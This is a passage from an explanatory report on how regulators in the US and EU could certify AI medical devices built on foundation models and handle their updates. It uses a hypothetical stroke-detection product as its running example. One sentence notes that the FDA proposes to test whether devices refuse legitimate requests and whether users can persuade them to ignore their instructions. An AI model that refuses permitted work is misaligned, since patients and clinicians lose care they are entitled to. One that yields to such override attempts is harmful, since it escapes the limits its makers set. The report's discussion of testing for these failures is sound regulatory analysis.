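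Secrecy causes another problem, because a device maker can't check conditions that it isn't allowed to read. In the car industry, the supplier gives its assumptions to the customer, who has to check them. A useful master file would therefore need a companion document that tells device makers the model's conditions of use and known failures, even if the architecture and training data stayed confidential.

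Model developers might also decline to take part. Innolitics reports that the FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medical devices may be a tiny market for a company that sells a general model to millions of customers. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in health care avoid functions the FDA regulates. Innolitics hopes a file could help a developer stand out from its rivals, which might happen if device makers began choosing models partly by how easily they could get them through review.

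The stroke software probably falls outside the paper's scope. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA defines generative AI as models that produce "derived synthetic content", such as text or images, and the stroke software produces a score. But its supplier may not have to wait for a new programme. When Innolitics asked the FDA about a product built on a foundation model in 2024, the agency suggested the existing master file programme, according to its minutes.

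A formal policy is unlikely to come soon. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that its main guidance followed years later.

### What commenters asked for

According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, with competing views on how to regulate these devices. The comment deadline was 19 October 2026.

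The U.S. Chamber of Commerce drew on feedback from device makers, model developers and health systems for its comment, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It objected to testing devices for general "competency", an idea the FDA had borrowed from the way medicine trains and licenses doctors. It preferred to test whether a device can perform particular tasks, such as gathering relevant information from a patient or recognising when the patient needs urgent help, under defined conditions. It also wanted industry and standards bodies to help develop the tests.

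The Chamber's argument about finished devices applies even more strongly to platforms. The maker of a stroke product would learn very little from a certificate that a model is "clinically competent", but a finding that the model extracts drug doses from typed discharge letters with a stated error rate would be useful to anyone building a product for that task. Shared tests could make such findings comparable. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain test data and carry out parts of the assessment.

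Organisations representing health care providers were more concerned about responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight to protect patients and support responsible innovation.

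When a device is built on another company's model, making "the developer" responsible doesn't settle which company should answer for a mistake. Under the master file proposal, the device maker would have to prove its whole product is safe, including a component it may not be able to inspect. This is reasonable up to a point, because the maker chose the model and decided how to use it. But if the supplier hid a known fault or replaced the model without notice, the device maker may have had no practical way to prevent the harm. A platform scheme would need to make the supplier responsible for the accuracy of its guarantee and the device maker responsible for meeting its conditions.

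Device companies disagree about how much they need new rules. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, told MedTech Dive that guidance on generative AI would be helpful but not critical, while UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, put more weight on the FDA taking the lead. The disagreement predates the paper. After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing tools were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025).

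### Technology certification in the VALID Act

Congress has considered a much bolder version of the idea for diagnostic tests. The VALID Act, first introduced in 2020, would have put laboratory-developed tests and commercial test kits under a single system of FDA oversight. To keep thousands of tests from needing separate reviews, the bill included "technology certification", which would have let a developer introduce a series of related tests after the FDA had reviewed one of them closely.

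The developer would have applied for a certificate covering a particular technology, such as a method of gene sequencing. The bill made laboratories ineligible if they lacked the federal certification for complex testing, and it also excluded developers with certain recent violations. The application would have described how the developer designs its tests, establishes their accuracy and handles complaints. It would also have included full evidence for a representative test demanding enough to show that the developer could properly validate the others.

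If the FDA was satisfied, it would have issued an order lasting up to four years. During that time the developer could have offered further tests without individual review if they used the same technology and stayed within the order's scope. The bill excluded high-risk tests. Its drafts also excluded or put extra conditions on some other kinds, such as tests for home use and tests with no established equivalent, though the details varied between versions.

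This combined an appraisal of the developer with a guarantee about the technology. It required considerably more than Harrison.ai's petition did, because the representative test had to be demanding and the FDA would also have examined the developer's procedures.

A version for medical AI could certify the maker's imaging platform, using its most difficult product as the representative. Certification would be good evidence that the platform's intake handles scans correctly and that the maker knows how to run a validation study. It would be weaker evidence of the next product's accuracy, for the same reason that the exemption for genetic tests was a poor precedent for radiology software. There may also be no single most difficult product, since a platform that detects faint bleeding in the brain can still be poor at finding blocked arteries.

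The bill failed mainly because of a dispute over whether the FDA should regulate laboratory tests at all. Supporters, including test-kit makers and some patient groups, wanted the same standards for both kinds of test. Many academic medical centres and pathologists argued that FDA requirements would be too expensive and would delay useful tests. In June 2022 the Senate HELP Committee included the VALID Act in its bill renewing the fees that companies pay the FDA, but the House's version and the law that Congress passed in September both left it out. Supporters then failed to get it into that December's spending law, although that law did create a platform designation for medicines. The House sponsors tried again in 2023, but the bill did not reach a vote of the full House, and the FDA went ahead with the rule that a Texas court later struck down.

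The bill's failure is weak evidence about whether technology certification would work, because the argument was mostly about the FDA's authority. Nobody has tried technology certification on diagnostic tests, so there is no record of how often a representative test would predict the quality of later tests.

### What the stroke software could inherit

A platform assessment would save the maker of the stroke software some work, but not the work that matters most to patients.

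| Matter | What a platform assessment could establish | What the maker would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The intake resists known attacks through image files | The product runs the assessed version and receives its patches |
| Version control | Each release of the foundation model has its own label and a record of changes | The product uses the release it claims to use |
| Training data | Where the supplier's scans came from and which patients are scarce among them | The product works for the scarce groups, on scans the model has not seen |
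| Consistency | The foundation model produces the same numbers for the same scan | The classifier copes with small differences between scans of the same patient |
| Accuracy for stroke | Very little | How many blocked arteries the software catches, and how many false alarms it raises |
| Effect on clinicians | Nothing | Whether alerts bring the stroke team sooner without delaying care for other patients |

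The supplier's records of its training data may be the most valuable thing the maker can inherit. If the maker tests its classifier on a public collection of brain scans that the supplier also used to train the foundation model, the software will probably do better on those scans than on new ones. The maker can't discover this from the test results, and the supplier may be unwilling to publish a full list of its sources. If the supplier gave the list to the FDA in a master file, a reviewer could compare it with the maker's test set and ask for new scans if the two overlapped.

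The maker still needs its own test of accuracy for stroke, even if the supplier has published excellent results. Those results came from the foundation model combined with the supplier's own classifier, threshold and choice of patients. The maker has a different classifier, and a hospital may scan older patients or use a different brand of scanner. The supplier's results are still a good reason to try the model.

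The effect on clinicians depends even less on the platform. If the software raises 20 false alarms a night, the stroke team may start responding more slowly to all alarms, including those for real strokes. Whether that happens depends on the threshold, the display, staffing and the team's other work, so no assessment of the intake or the foundation model could reveal it.

### Why a model's behaviour is hard to guarantee

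Most of the guarantees a maker can inherit concern a component's identity, history or engineering, and these can be firm. For example, a digital fingerprint can show that a model's file hasn't changed, and an auditor can compare a statement about training data with the supplier's records. It is much harder to state a guarantee about how a general-purpose model will behave.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a model gets 3,000 representative cases right without an error, an assessor can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000, but only for the same mix of cases. To establish the same bound separately for every combination of five scanner brands, four age groups and ten diseases, the assessor would need 3,000 cases for each of 200 combinations, or 600,000 in all. A maker that needs only one disease and two scanner brands needs far fewer cases.

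Nobody can list all the combinations for a model that converses. The FDA acknowledges in its paper that the possible inputs and outputs may be too numerous to test, MedTech Dive reports. Lenz points out that a device's pass marks should follow from its design requirements, but that the FDA doesn't explain how to write those requirements for a product that gives varying outputs and may keep changing. Without clear requirements, an assessor can't guarantee that the model does what it is supposed to do.

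One response is to pin the version, so that a product uses one fixed release of the model until the device maker decides to change it. The guarantee then at least applies to a model that doesn't change. Pinning is easy if the model runs on the maker's own computers, but if it runs on the supplier's servers, the maker has to trust the supplier or check for changes itself. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a fixed set of tests every night would be enough to detect unannounced changes to a supplier's model.

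The stroke software's foundation model should give identical numbers for an identical scan, so a single rerun would almost certainly reveal a replacement. A generative model may word its answer differently each time, so the maker would have to compare error rates instead. Suppose the model normally gets 2 percent of 500 test cases wrong, or ten a night, and an update raises that to 3 percent, or fifteen. The nightly count varies by about three in either direction by chance alone, so fifteen errors on one night wouldn't clearly indicate a change.

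Device makers can't pin their devices to one platform version forever, because suppliers retire old versions and old versions keep their faults. If many devices depend on the same release, they may all have to switch to a new one at once, and their makers and the FDA would face a rush of testing.

Another response is to restrict what the model does inside the product, so that the guarantee has less to cover. Innolitics cites UpDoc's software for following up with patients between visits, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol limits what the software can do, and a clinician supervises. However, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device using generative AI, so the agency may not count a product built this way as a generative AI device.

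Such limits remove much of the flexibility that made a general model attractive. They also need testing. The FDA proposes to test, among other abilities, whether a device stays within its intended scope when users try to persuade it to ignore its instructions, and whether it refuses legitimate requests.

Neither pinning nor restriction works for long unless the supplier gives notice of its changes. The FDA is considering ways to control such changes, from internal records to advance authorisation. Hall Render advises device makers to review their contracts for terms on versions, notice of updates, audit rights, help with incidents, and plans for service interruptions. A large device company may get all of these, but a start-up that pays a leading AI company a few thousand dollars a month will more likely have to accept the standard terms.

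A master file could help the start-up if the supplier promised the FDA, and therefore all its medical customers, the same period of notice. Two weeks would be too short for the maker of the stroke software to collect scans, retrain its classifier to work with the new model's numbers, and compare the two versions on the same patients, but six months might be enough.

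## Deciding which changes need a new review

With six months' notice, the maker of the stroke software could test the supplier's new model properly, but it would still have to work out whether it needed a regulator's approval before releasing the new version. Any scheme that re-assesses only what has changed needs a rule for this. The rule should require outside review of dangerous changes without requiring so many reviews that certification saves little.

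In the United States, the maker of a 510(k) device decides for itself whether a change needs a new clearance. The maker needs one if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply that test, and the FDA still lists it as final guidance. A maker that decides against a new submission records its reasons and releases the change. The FDA may not read that record unless an inspector asks for it.

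### The FDA's questions about software

A maker needs a new 510(k) if its risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even if the new version then passes every routine test. The rule covers improvements as well as harms. A company that changes its software to improve patients' outcomes significantly, or in response to injuries, will probably need a new clearance because it intends a significant effect.

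For other changes, the maker works through four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen security, with no other effect on the device? If so, it probably needs no new clearance.
2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, it probably needs no new clearance either.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't adequately control, or does it call for a new or altered safeguard against serious harm? If so, it probably needs a clearance.
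4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? If so, it probably needs a clearance.

Serious harm means death, permanent impairment, or an injury that needs professional treatment. Software tends to fail systematically instead of at random, so makers often can't estimate how likely a failure is. In that case, the FDA advises them to judge the risk only by how severe the harm could be.

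The same fault can need different treatment depending on its cause. In two of the FDA's examples, a laboratory analyser mixes new records about its chemicals with old ones. In one, a programmer made a coding mistake, so the repair returns the analyser to its specification and the maker only has to record it. In the other, the code followed a badly worded requirement, so the repair changes the specification and the maker has to go on to the questions about risk and performance.

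That distinction is hard to apply to AI. Suppose the stroke software caught 94 percent of blockages when the FDA cleared it, but only 90 percent after hospitals bought new scanners. If retraining restored the 94 percent, the maker could argue that it had only returned the product to its specification. But the retrained classifier might miss different patients, and the FDA warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims stay the same. The exemption applies much more clearly to a rollback to the cleared version.

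The amount of code changed matters little. Replacing the company logo on every screen may mean altering many parts of the program, but it probably needs no new clearance. In another example, a surgical robot stops moving when its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. The maker widens this limit to reduce false alarms, and its own analysis finds the new limit safe. The change still needs a new 510(k) because the limit protects patients from serious harm.

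Makers can't avoid review by dividing a large change into small ones. For each change, they must compare the new version with the one the FDA last cleared, not with the previous release. If each of five successive updates lowers accuracy by one percentage point, the maker must evaluate the fifth as a five-point loss. When only one change in a batch needs clearance, the maker may release the others immediately if they work independently of it, and should describe them in the new submission.

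This system is weak because the company judges its own changes and saves months when it decides they aren't significant. The FDA acknowledges in the guidance that it and the makers have sometimes interpreted "major" and "significant" differently. It's also hard to know how often makers decide wrongly, since no one outside the company learns of a mistake until an inspector finds it or a patient is harmed.

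### Agreeing on the tests in advance

In a predetermined change control plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make and the test each must pass, and the FDA reviews the list together with the device. If a listed change later passes its test, the maker can release it without a new submission. The need for a new review therefore depends largely on whether the change passed its test, rather than on what the change could do. Innolitics described the idea at an FDA meeting in 2024 as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved."

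The FDA authorised the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the device law. The section lets the FDA require a maker to keep the labelling accurate as the device changes, meet set performance levels, and give notice if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

The FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. The FDA used the same three-part structure in the December 2024 edition, where it describes each part in detail. The table applies this structure to the retrained classifier, using invented figures.

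| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for the stroke software |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it may happen, whether people or software carry it out, and whether every site gets the same version | Engineers retrain the classifier up to twice a year on scans from more hospitals, and all customers get the same version |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks fixed in advance | Each version must catch nearly as many blockages as the cleared one, without more false alarms, on scans that the developers have never seen |
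| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the tests control the risks | New versions may work better on new scanners but miss strokes that the cleared version caught |

The protocol is the most important part of the plan. It requires the maker to keep its test scans away from the engineers who train the model, and to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If a version fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version. The maker may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

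The FDA illustrates this with intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure or oxygen level suggests the patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants fewer false alarms. Its plan lets it retrain the model as long as the sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software catches, falls no more than a set amount below the original device's. This amount is called the non-inferiority margin. In the example, a retrained version stays within the margin, so the maker releases it, updates the labelling and tells users.

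In another scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. This might help patients more than fewer false alarms would. But the plan includes no test of predictions, so the maker needs to file a new submission before it can offer the device for this use.

Another of the FDA's examples, closely resembling the stroke software, is a program that moves chest X-rays up the radiologist's queue when a feeding tube may be in the wrong place. Its plan covers better detection of misplaced tubes and more types of X-ray machine. The plan doesn't cover a function for detecting collapsed lungs, even though the maker trained that function on the same images and found it equally accurate. This matches the FDA's answer to Harrison.ai that success with one finding doesn't establish success with another.

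### What a plan can't do

By law, the changes in a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. In its guidance, the FDA also generally wants plans to stay within the device's indications for use, the more detailed statement of which patients and conditions the device is for. It recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so "Improve the model as new techniques appear" would be too vague. The FDA will consider plans in which the software updates itself, but it suggests firm limits on what the software may change and encourages makers to discuss such plans with the agency early.

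The trade group AdvaMed has objected to the FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI, calling it "inconsistent with the statutory authority" for these plans (McCarty, 2025, *Advamed AI policy document criticizes FDA's AI PCCP guidance*).

A maker also has to follow the plan exactly. In one example, a company makes software that recommends ventilator settings and retrains it for a patient group named in its plan. The company has to use a different reference standard from the one it had promised, so it needs a new submission. A company that releases a significant change outside its plan is generally selling the device illegally, and the FDA can seize the product or go to court.

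These conditions may help explain why only about a tenth of the AI devices in Innolitics' 2025 count had a plan. The maker has to design tests for changes it may never make, and revising the plan later usually takes another submission. If the FDA and the maker can't resolve problems with a proposed plan, the maker can withdraw it and still get the device authorised.

Section 515C also keeps the 510(k) system from gradually weakening. A competitor that cites the device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, as it was before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Otherwise a company could justify a new product by comparing it with an update that no reviewer had seen.

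### European and aviation rules

The phrase "significant change" has a narrower role in European device law. Devices certified under the EU's older directives may stay on the market for a transitional period, as long as their makers don't significantly change their design or intended purpose. In its guidance on these devices, the MDCG generally counts a changed algorithm as significant, but not a security update or a minor bug fix. A maker that retrains its model may therefore lose the transitional period and need a certificate under the current regulation, which gives it a strong reason to keep an ageing model unchanged.

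The risk class matters more for devices already certified under the current regulation, because a notified body generally has to approve changes only to class III devices.

The AI Act adds a test of "substantial modification". A change counts if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the same article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical file.

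The stroke software doesn't learn on its own, so the exception in Article 43(4) doesn't literally cover it, but the general definition probably leads to the same result because it also excludes planned changes. This approach resembles the American plan, but outside review is less certain. The FDA reviews every plan before the maker can use it, whereas a provider of hiring software under internal control would write and assess its own list of planned changes. A class IIb device maker's list would be in a technical file that the notified body might not sample.

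In the United States and Europe, a company that significantly changes a certified aircraft must generally show aviation regulators that the changed aircraft meets current safety requirements, not just those that applied when the type was first certified. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used for certification no longer hold. Exceptions cover areas the change doesn't affect and cases where meeting the newer requirements would add little safety or be impractical.

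A test of assumptions would suit AI quite well. The FDA's evidence on the stroke software depended on the classifier receiving the kind of numbers it was trained on, and a new foundation model breaks that assumption however good it is. The rule still leaves a lot to judgement, as when Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a change to a type first certified in 1967.

### When the supplier makes the change

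These rules mostly assume that the maker knows about a change and decides when to release it. If the foundation model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may change it at any time without telling the maker. The maker can require notice of such changes in its contract and rerun fixed tests to look for an unannounced replacement, as the previous section described. In its 2017 guidance, the FDA already expected makers to know which versions of other companies' software their devices contained, even when the 510(k) didn't list them.

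The ordinary rules apply even when a supplier makes the change. If a change needs a new 510(k), the maker can't legally sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. A supplier that suddenly replaced its model could therefore leave the maker with an uncleared product on the market, even though the maker had changed nothing. The maker would have to return to the old model or stop supplying the software.

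The FDA took up the problem in its August 2026 discussion paper. The paper covers only generative AI, but the difficulty is the same for any device that depends on another company's model. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) says such a device may change through deliberate modification, passive evolution of the model, or an update to another company's foundation model. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering responses that range from a record in the maker's quality system to authorisation before release, and change control plans are one possible mechanism. The FDA hasn't decided which response each change needs. Innolitics notes that the FDA asks which changes could stay within the quality system and, in a separate question, how to handle a supplier's updates.

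An internal record would be enough for some updates. If the supplier moves the same model to faster computers, the maker can run stored scans through it and confirm that the numbers haven't changed. If the numbers differ, a record isn't enough, because the maker would be judging alone whether a possibly serious change was harmless.

A plan is the most attractive option in principle. The maker could promise to adopt a new release only after the finished product passed the same tests it passed before clearance. Hall Render reports that the FDA is considering a similar approach, in which the maker would test a changed device on the capabilities covered by the original assessment and compare the results. But Hall Render adds that makers may be unable to specify changes to generative AI fully in advance. Under the current guidance, makers should describe each change and explain any alteration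 to the model's architecture, but a supplier may not tell them what it altered.

One of the FDA's examples suggests a way round this. A program that analyses photographs of skin has a plan for adding new smartphones, which other companies design and sell. The plan sets minimum specifications for the camera and a minimum performance for the finished product, and the program's maker can add any phone that meets both. A plan for foundation models could work the same way if someone could write the equivalent of a camera specification. This is much harder, because a few measurements describe most of what matters about a camera, and nobody has a similarly short list of measurements for a large model.

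Authorisation before release gives the most protection against a bad model, but only if the old one keeps running in the meantime. If the maker needs six months to adapt and test its classifier and the FDA then takes the average 141 days, the supplier has to maintain the old version for nearly 11 months. Even if the maker is a large enough customer to negotiate that, the supplier may want to withdraw the old model sooner because of a security flaw.

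A model may also drift without an update, so the maker has no update to classify. Lenz suggests that the FDA may have to revise the quality rules themselves to deal with this.

### The four updates in America and Europe

The table shows the likely answers for the stroke software. The European columns cover both of the classes it might fall into.

| Update | US, without a plan | US, with a suitable plan | EU, class III | EU, class IIb |
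|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Record and release | No plan needed | Probably record and release | Record and release |
| New alert threshold | New 510(k) | Release if it passes | Notified body approves first | Maker follows its own audited procedures |
| Retrained classifier | New 510(k) | Release if it passes | Notified body approves first | Maker follows its own audited procedures |
| Replacement foundation model | New 510(k) | Doubtful that a plan could cover it | Notified body approves first | Maker follows its own audited procedures |

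The security patch needs no new review only if it has no other effect. The maker can check this by running the same scans through the old and new intake and comparing the output. If the patched version crops a few images differently, the maker has to go on to the questions about risk and performance, even if it had a good reason for the patch.

The alert threshold shows why improvements need review too. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a blockage, a lower threshold raises the number of blockages caught from 46 to 48 and the number of false alarms from 60 to 110. Two more patients get faster treatment, but the stroke team has to look at 52 more alerts. Whether the benefit justifies the extra work is a clinical judgement, and the maker's sales staff may not be the best people to make it. The maker could avoid repeated reviews by asking the FDA at the start to clear a range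 of thresholds, with evidence for both ends. Later adjustments within that range would then stay within the specification.

The gap between the systems is widest for the retrained classifier. An American maker without a plan would wait about five months for an average review. A European maker of the same product in class IIb could release the update as soon as its own procedures allowed, and the notified body might see the evidence only at a later audit, or not at all if it didn't sample that file. The European maker's patients would benefit sooner from a good update but have less protection from a bad one. How much less depends on how good the company's procedures are, which the notified body's audit is supposed to determine.

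From August 2028 the AI Act could complicate the European answers. Retraining and new thresholds would not be substantial modifications under the Act if the maker had listed them in advance. For a class III device, the notified body would still have to approve them, because the current device regulation has no matching exception for planned changes. A foundation model the maker hadn't listed could count as a substantial modification in either class if it affected the software's accuracy or robustness. It's unclear what a new conformity assessment would involve for a class IIb device, since the device procedure may not require anyone outside the company to read that product's file.

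### A plan for one product and a certificate for a company

A change control plan gives a company some of the freedom that manufacturer certification is meant to give, but it rests on different evidence. The FDA has seen the particular change described in the plan and agreed to the test for it. With a certificate, an assessor has found only that the company usually chooses sensible tests, and the company chooses the next one itself. The plan is therefore the safer basis for releasing a retrained classifier, because it sets a limit on missed strokes in advance.

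Each plan covers only one product. A maker with ten imaging products needs ten plans, even if it retrains and tests all ten in the same way. The FDA already allows a little reuse. A maker that wants to test a change differently from how it tested the original device can support the new method by citing another submission that used it for similar changes. A regulator could go further by approving a company's standard protocol once, then reviewing only the pass marks and test data for each product. That would remove much of the repetition, and the regulator would still check each product's results.

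Under American law, a company's conduct can also hurt its plans but not help them. The FDA must refuse a plan for a device that needs premarket approval if the maker's manufacturing methods or controls break the quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it may withhold clearance if the maker's failure to follow those rules is likely to put patients at serious risk. Congress could give companies with excellent records a right to broader plans by, for instance, letting certified companies add new scanner models or patient subgroups to a plan themselves, as long as they kept the agreed pass marks.

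Neither arrangement deals easily with a fault that nobody foresaw. Suppose a scanner manufacturer changes how it compresses images, and the stroke software starts to miss blockages at 30 hospitals. The software's maker finds a fix in two days, but the fix changes how the software prepares every scan, and no item in the plan covers that. The maker can switch the software off at those hospitals while it waits for the FDA. A certificate could let it release the fix at once and send the evidence afterwards. That would help patients at those hospitals a good deal, but it would mean relying on the company's judgement when it was in a hurry and had no agreed test to apply.

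## Whether a change to one AI component affects the rest

That two-day fix would change only the image intake, but every later component works on the scans the intake passes along. If the maker retests only the intake, it assumes that its earlier evidence about the foundation model, the classifier and the alert threshold still holds. Any scheme that re-certifies only new components rests on the same assumption.

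### When old evidence survives a change

For ordinary software, the assumption is often sound. If a security patch leaves the intake's output unchanged and the intake runs about as fast as before, the later components receive the same input and their test results remain valid. This only works if the intake's specification covers everything the other components depend on and someone can check that the new code meets it.

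Ordinary testing checks only a sample of files, while a machine-checked proof can cover every file up to a stated size. Such proofs used to take a great deal of labor. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would greatly reduce this labor, and that it doesn't matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs.

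The maker of the stroke software could use a proof like this to show that a malicious file can't corrupt the intake's memory, and could have AI redo the proof after each security patch. But a proof covers only the property that someone has written down, and nobody can write "finds blocked arteries" as an exact rule. Re-certifying the model therefore remains hard, even as re-certifying the conventional components gets easier.

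### Why learned components are different

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls this difficulty the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model adapts to its training data, including the flaws. Suppose the stroke software's intake has always made scans from one brand of scanner slightly too dark, and the classifier has learned to allow for this. If an engineer corrects the brightness, the classifier will still compensate for the old fault.

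Sculley and colleagues also pointed out that a better component can make the whole product worse. For example, software might raise an alert if either of two models detects a blockage. Each model misses 10 blockages in 100, but they share only one miss, so the product misses one. The maker then replaces one model with a better one that misses only five. If the other model also misses those five, the product now misses five instead of one, even though the new model does better than the old one when tested alone.

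CACE establishes that the maker can't rule out a change's effect on the other components without testing them. Taken literally, it is an overstatement, since many changes have no noticeable effect.

### Sound parts, wrong result

A real example is CAD4TB, tuberculosis screening software that scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100. Each screening programme chooses the score above which people get a laboratory test. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) ran three successive versions in *CAD4TB software updates*, using X-rays from a rural district of South Africa, where laboratory tests had confirmed tuberculosis in 99 people. In the table, overall accuracy is the probability that the software scores a person with tuberculosis higher than a person without it.

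| Version | Overall accuracy | Median score | Cases caught at a threshold of 40 | Threshold that best matches a radiologist's catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 28 | 79.8% | 40 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 35 | 88.9% | 47 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 11 | 66.7% | 20 |

The three versions were about equally good at ranking patients, and 40 was a sensible threshold for version 5. But a programme that kept a threshold of 40 when it moved from version 6 to version 7 would have missed 33 of the 99 cases instead of 11. The threshold hadn't changed, and an assessor who examined only the new model would have found nothing wrong with it.

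The study was retrospective, so the mismatch harmed no patients, and with 99 cases the percentages are rough. The shift in scores is much clearer because it appeared across 9,912 X-rays. Fehr and colleagues add that developers treat the changes between versions as proprietary, so users cannot tell a faster version from one with a new scale. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) knew of no earlier independent comparison for that product when they wrote *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions*.

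A new component can also affect patients it has no information about. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated an update to a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission to hospital. The update added laboratory results, which only some patients had by three hours after arrival. They used 78,475 visits to one hospital to compare the updated model with one retrained on the old inputs.

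The update caught more of the admitted patients overall. But among admitted patients without laboratory results, only 4.2 percent were on a list of the 20 percent of visits at highest risk, compared with 18.8 percent under the retrained model. Data from a second hospital gave nearly the same result, 4.9 against 22.6 percent. The patients without results were as sick as before, but they were now competing for places on the list with patients whose scores the new data had raised. When the researchers replaced the laboratory values with random noise, the loss disappeared, which suggests that the information that improved the update also caused the loss.

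The people who use the software are also part of the system. A stroke team learns from experience which alerts it can trust, and an update can make that experience misleading. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) proposes a test in which the new version must give the right advice in every case where the old version did and the user trusts the software. The test is so strict that few updates would pass it.

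### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. For example, a maker might test both versions on the same 1,000 cases and find that the old one gets 920 right and the new one 930, but with 40 negative flips.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 880 | 40 | 920 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 30 | 80 |
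| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The update corrects 50 mistakes and introduces 40 new ones, for a net gain of ten cases. The same two accuracy figures are consistent with any number of new mistakes, or negative flips, from 0 to 70, so a maker that reports only accuracy has not shown how many patients would get a wrong result because of the update.

Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of negative flips by all cases, which gives 40 / 1,000, or 4 percent. Others divide it by the cases the old model got right, which gives 40 / 920, or about 4.3 percent. The two rates are close here but differ greatly when the old model was often wrong, so a regulator that sets a limit has to specify which one it means.

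Negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, can appear even when nobody has tried to change anything. Yan and colleagues report that two copies of the same image classifier, trained on the same data from different random starting points, were both 78.3 percent accurate but differed on 10.4 percent of the images. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one copy with the other introduces errors on about 5 percent of the images without improving overall accuracy.

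In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured flips in five updates to openly available language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives negative flips as a share of the questions the old version answered correctly.

| Update | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | Short programs (MBPP) |
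|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 29.3% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 27.4% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 12.9% |

Accuracy rose in 19 of these 20 comparisons. In the most striking case, Mistral's accuracy on competition maths rose by 1.8 points, but the new version failed more than half of the problems the old one had solved.

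Some of these rates probably exaggerate the problem. On the exam questions, with up to ten options each, the old versions were right only 28 to 42 percent of the time, so some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses. The models are also small and date from 2023 to 2025. Where the old model was strong, as with Qwen 2.5 on school maths, the rate was only 2.6 percent.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each to reduce the role of luck. Qwen 3's average accuracy was 2.8 points higher, and it was reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. Cacioli found similar numbers of declines after shuffling the version labels, so the count of declines is weaker evidence than the count of improvements. But lucky guesses cannot easily explain such large changes on individual questions.

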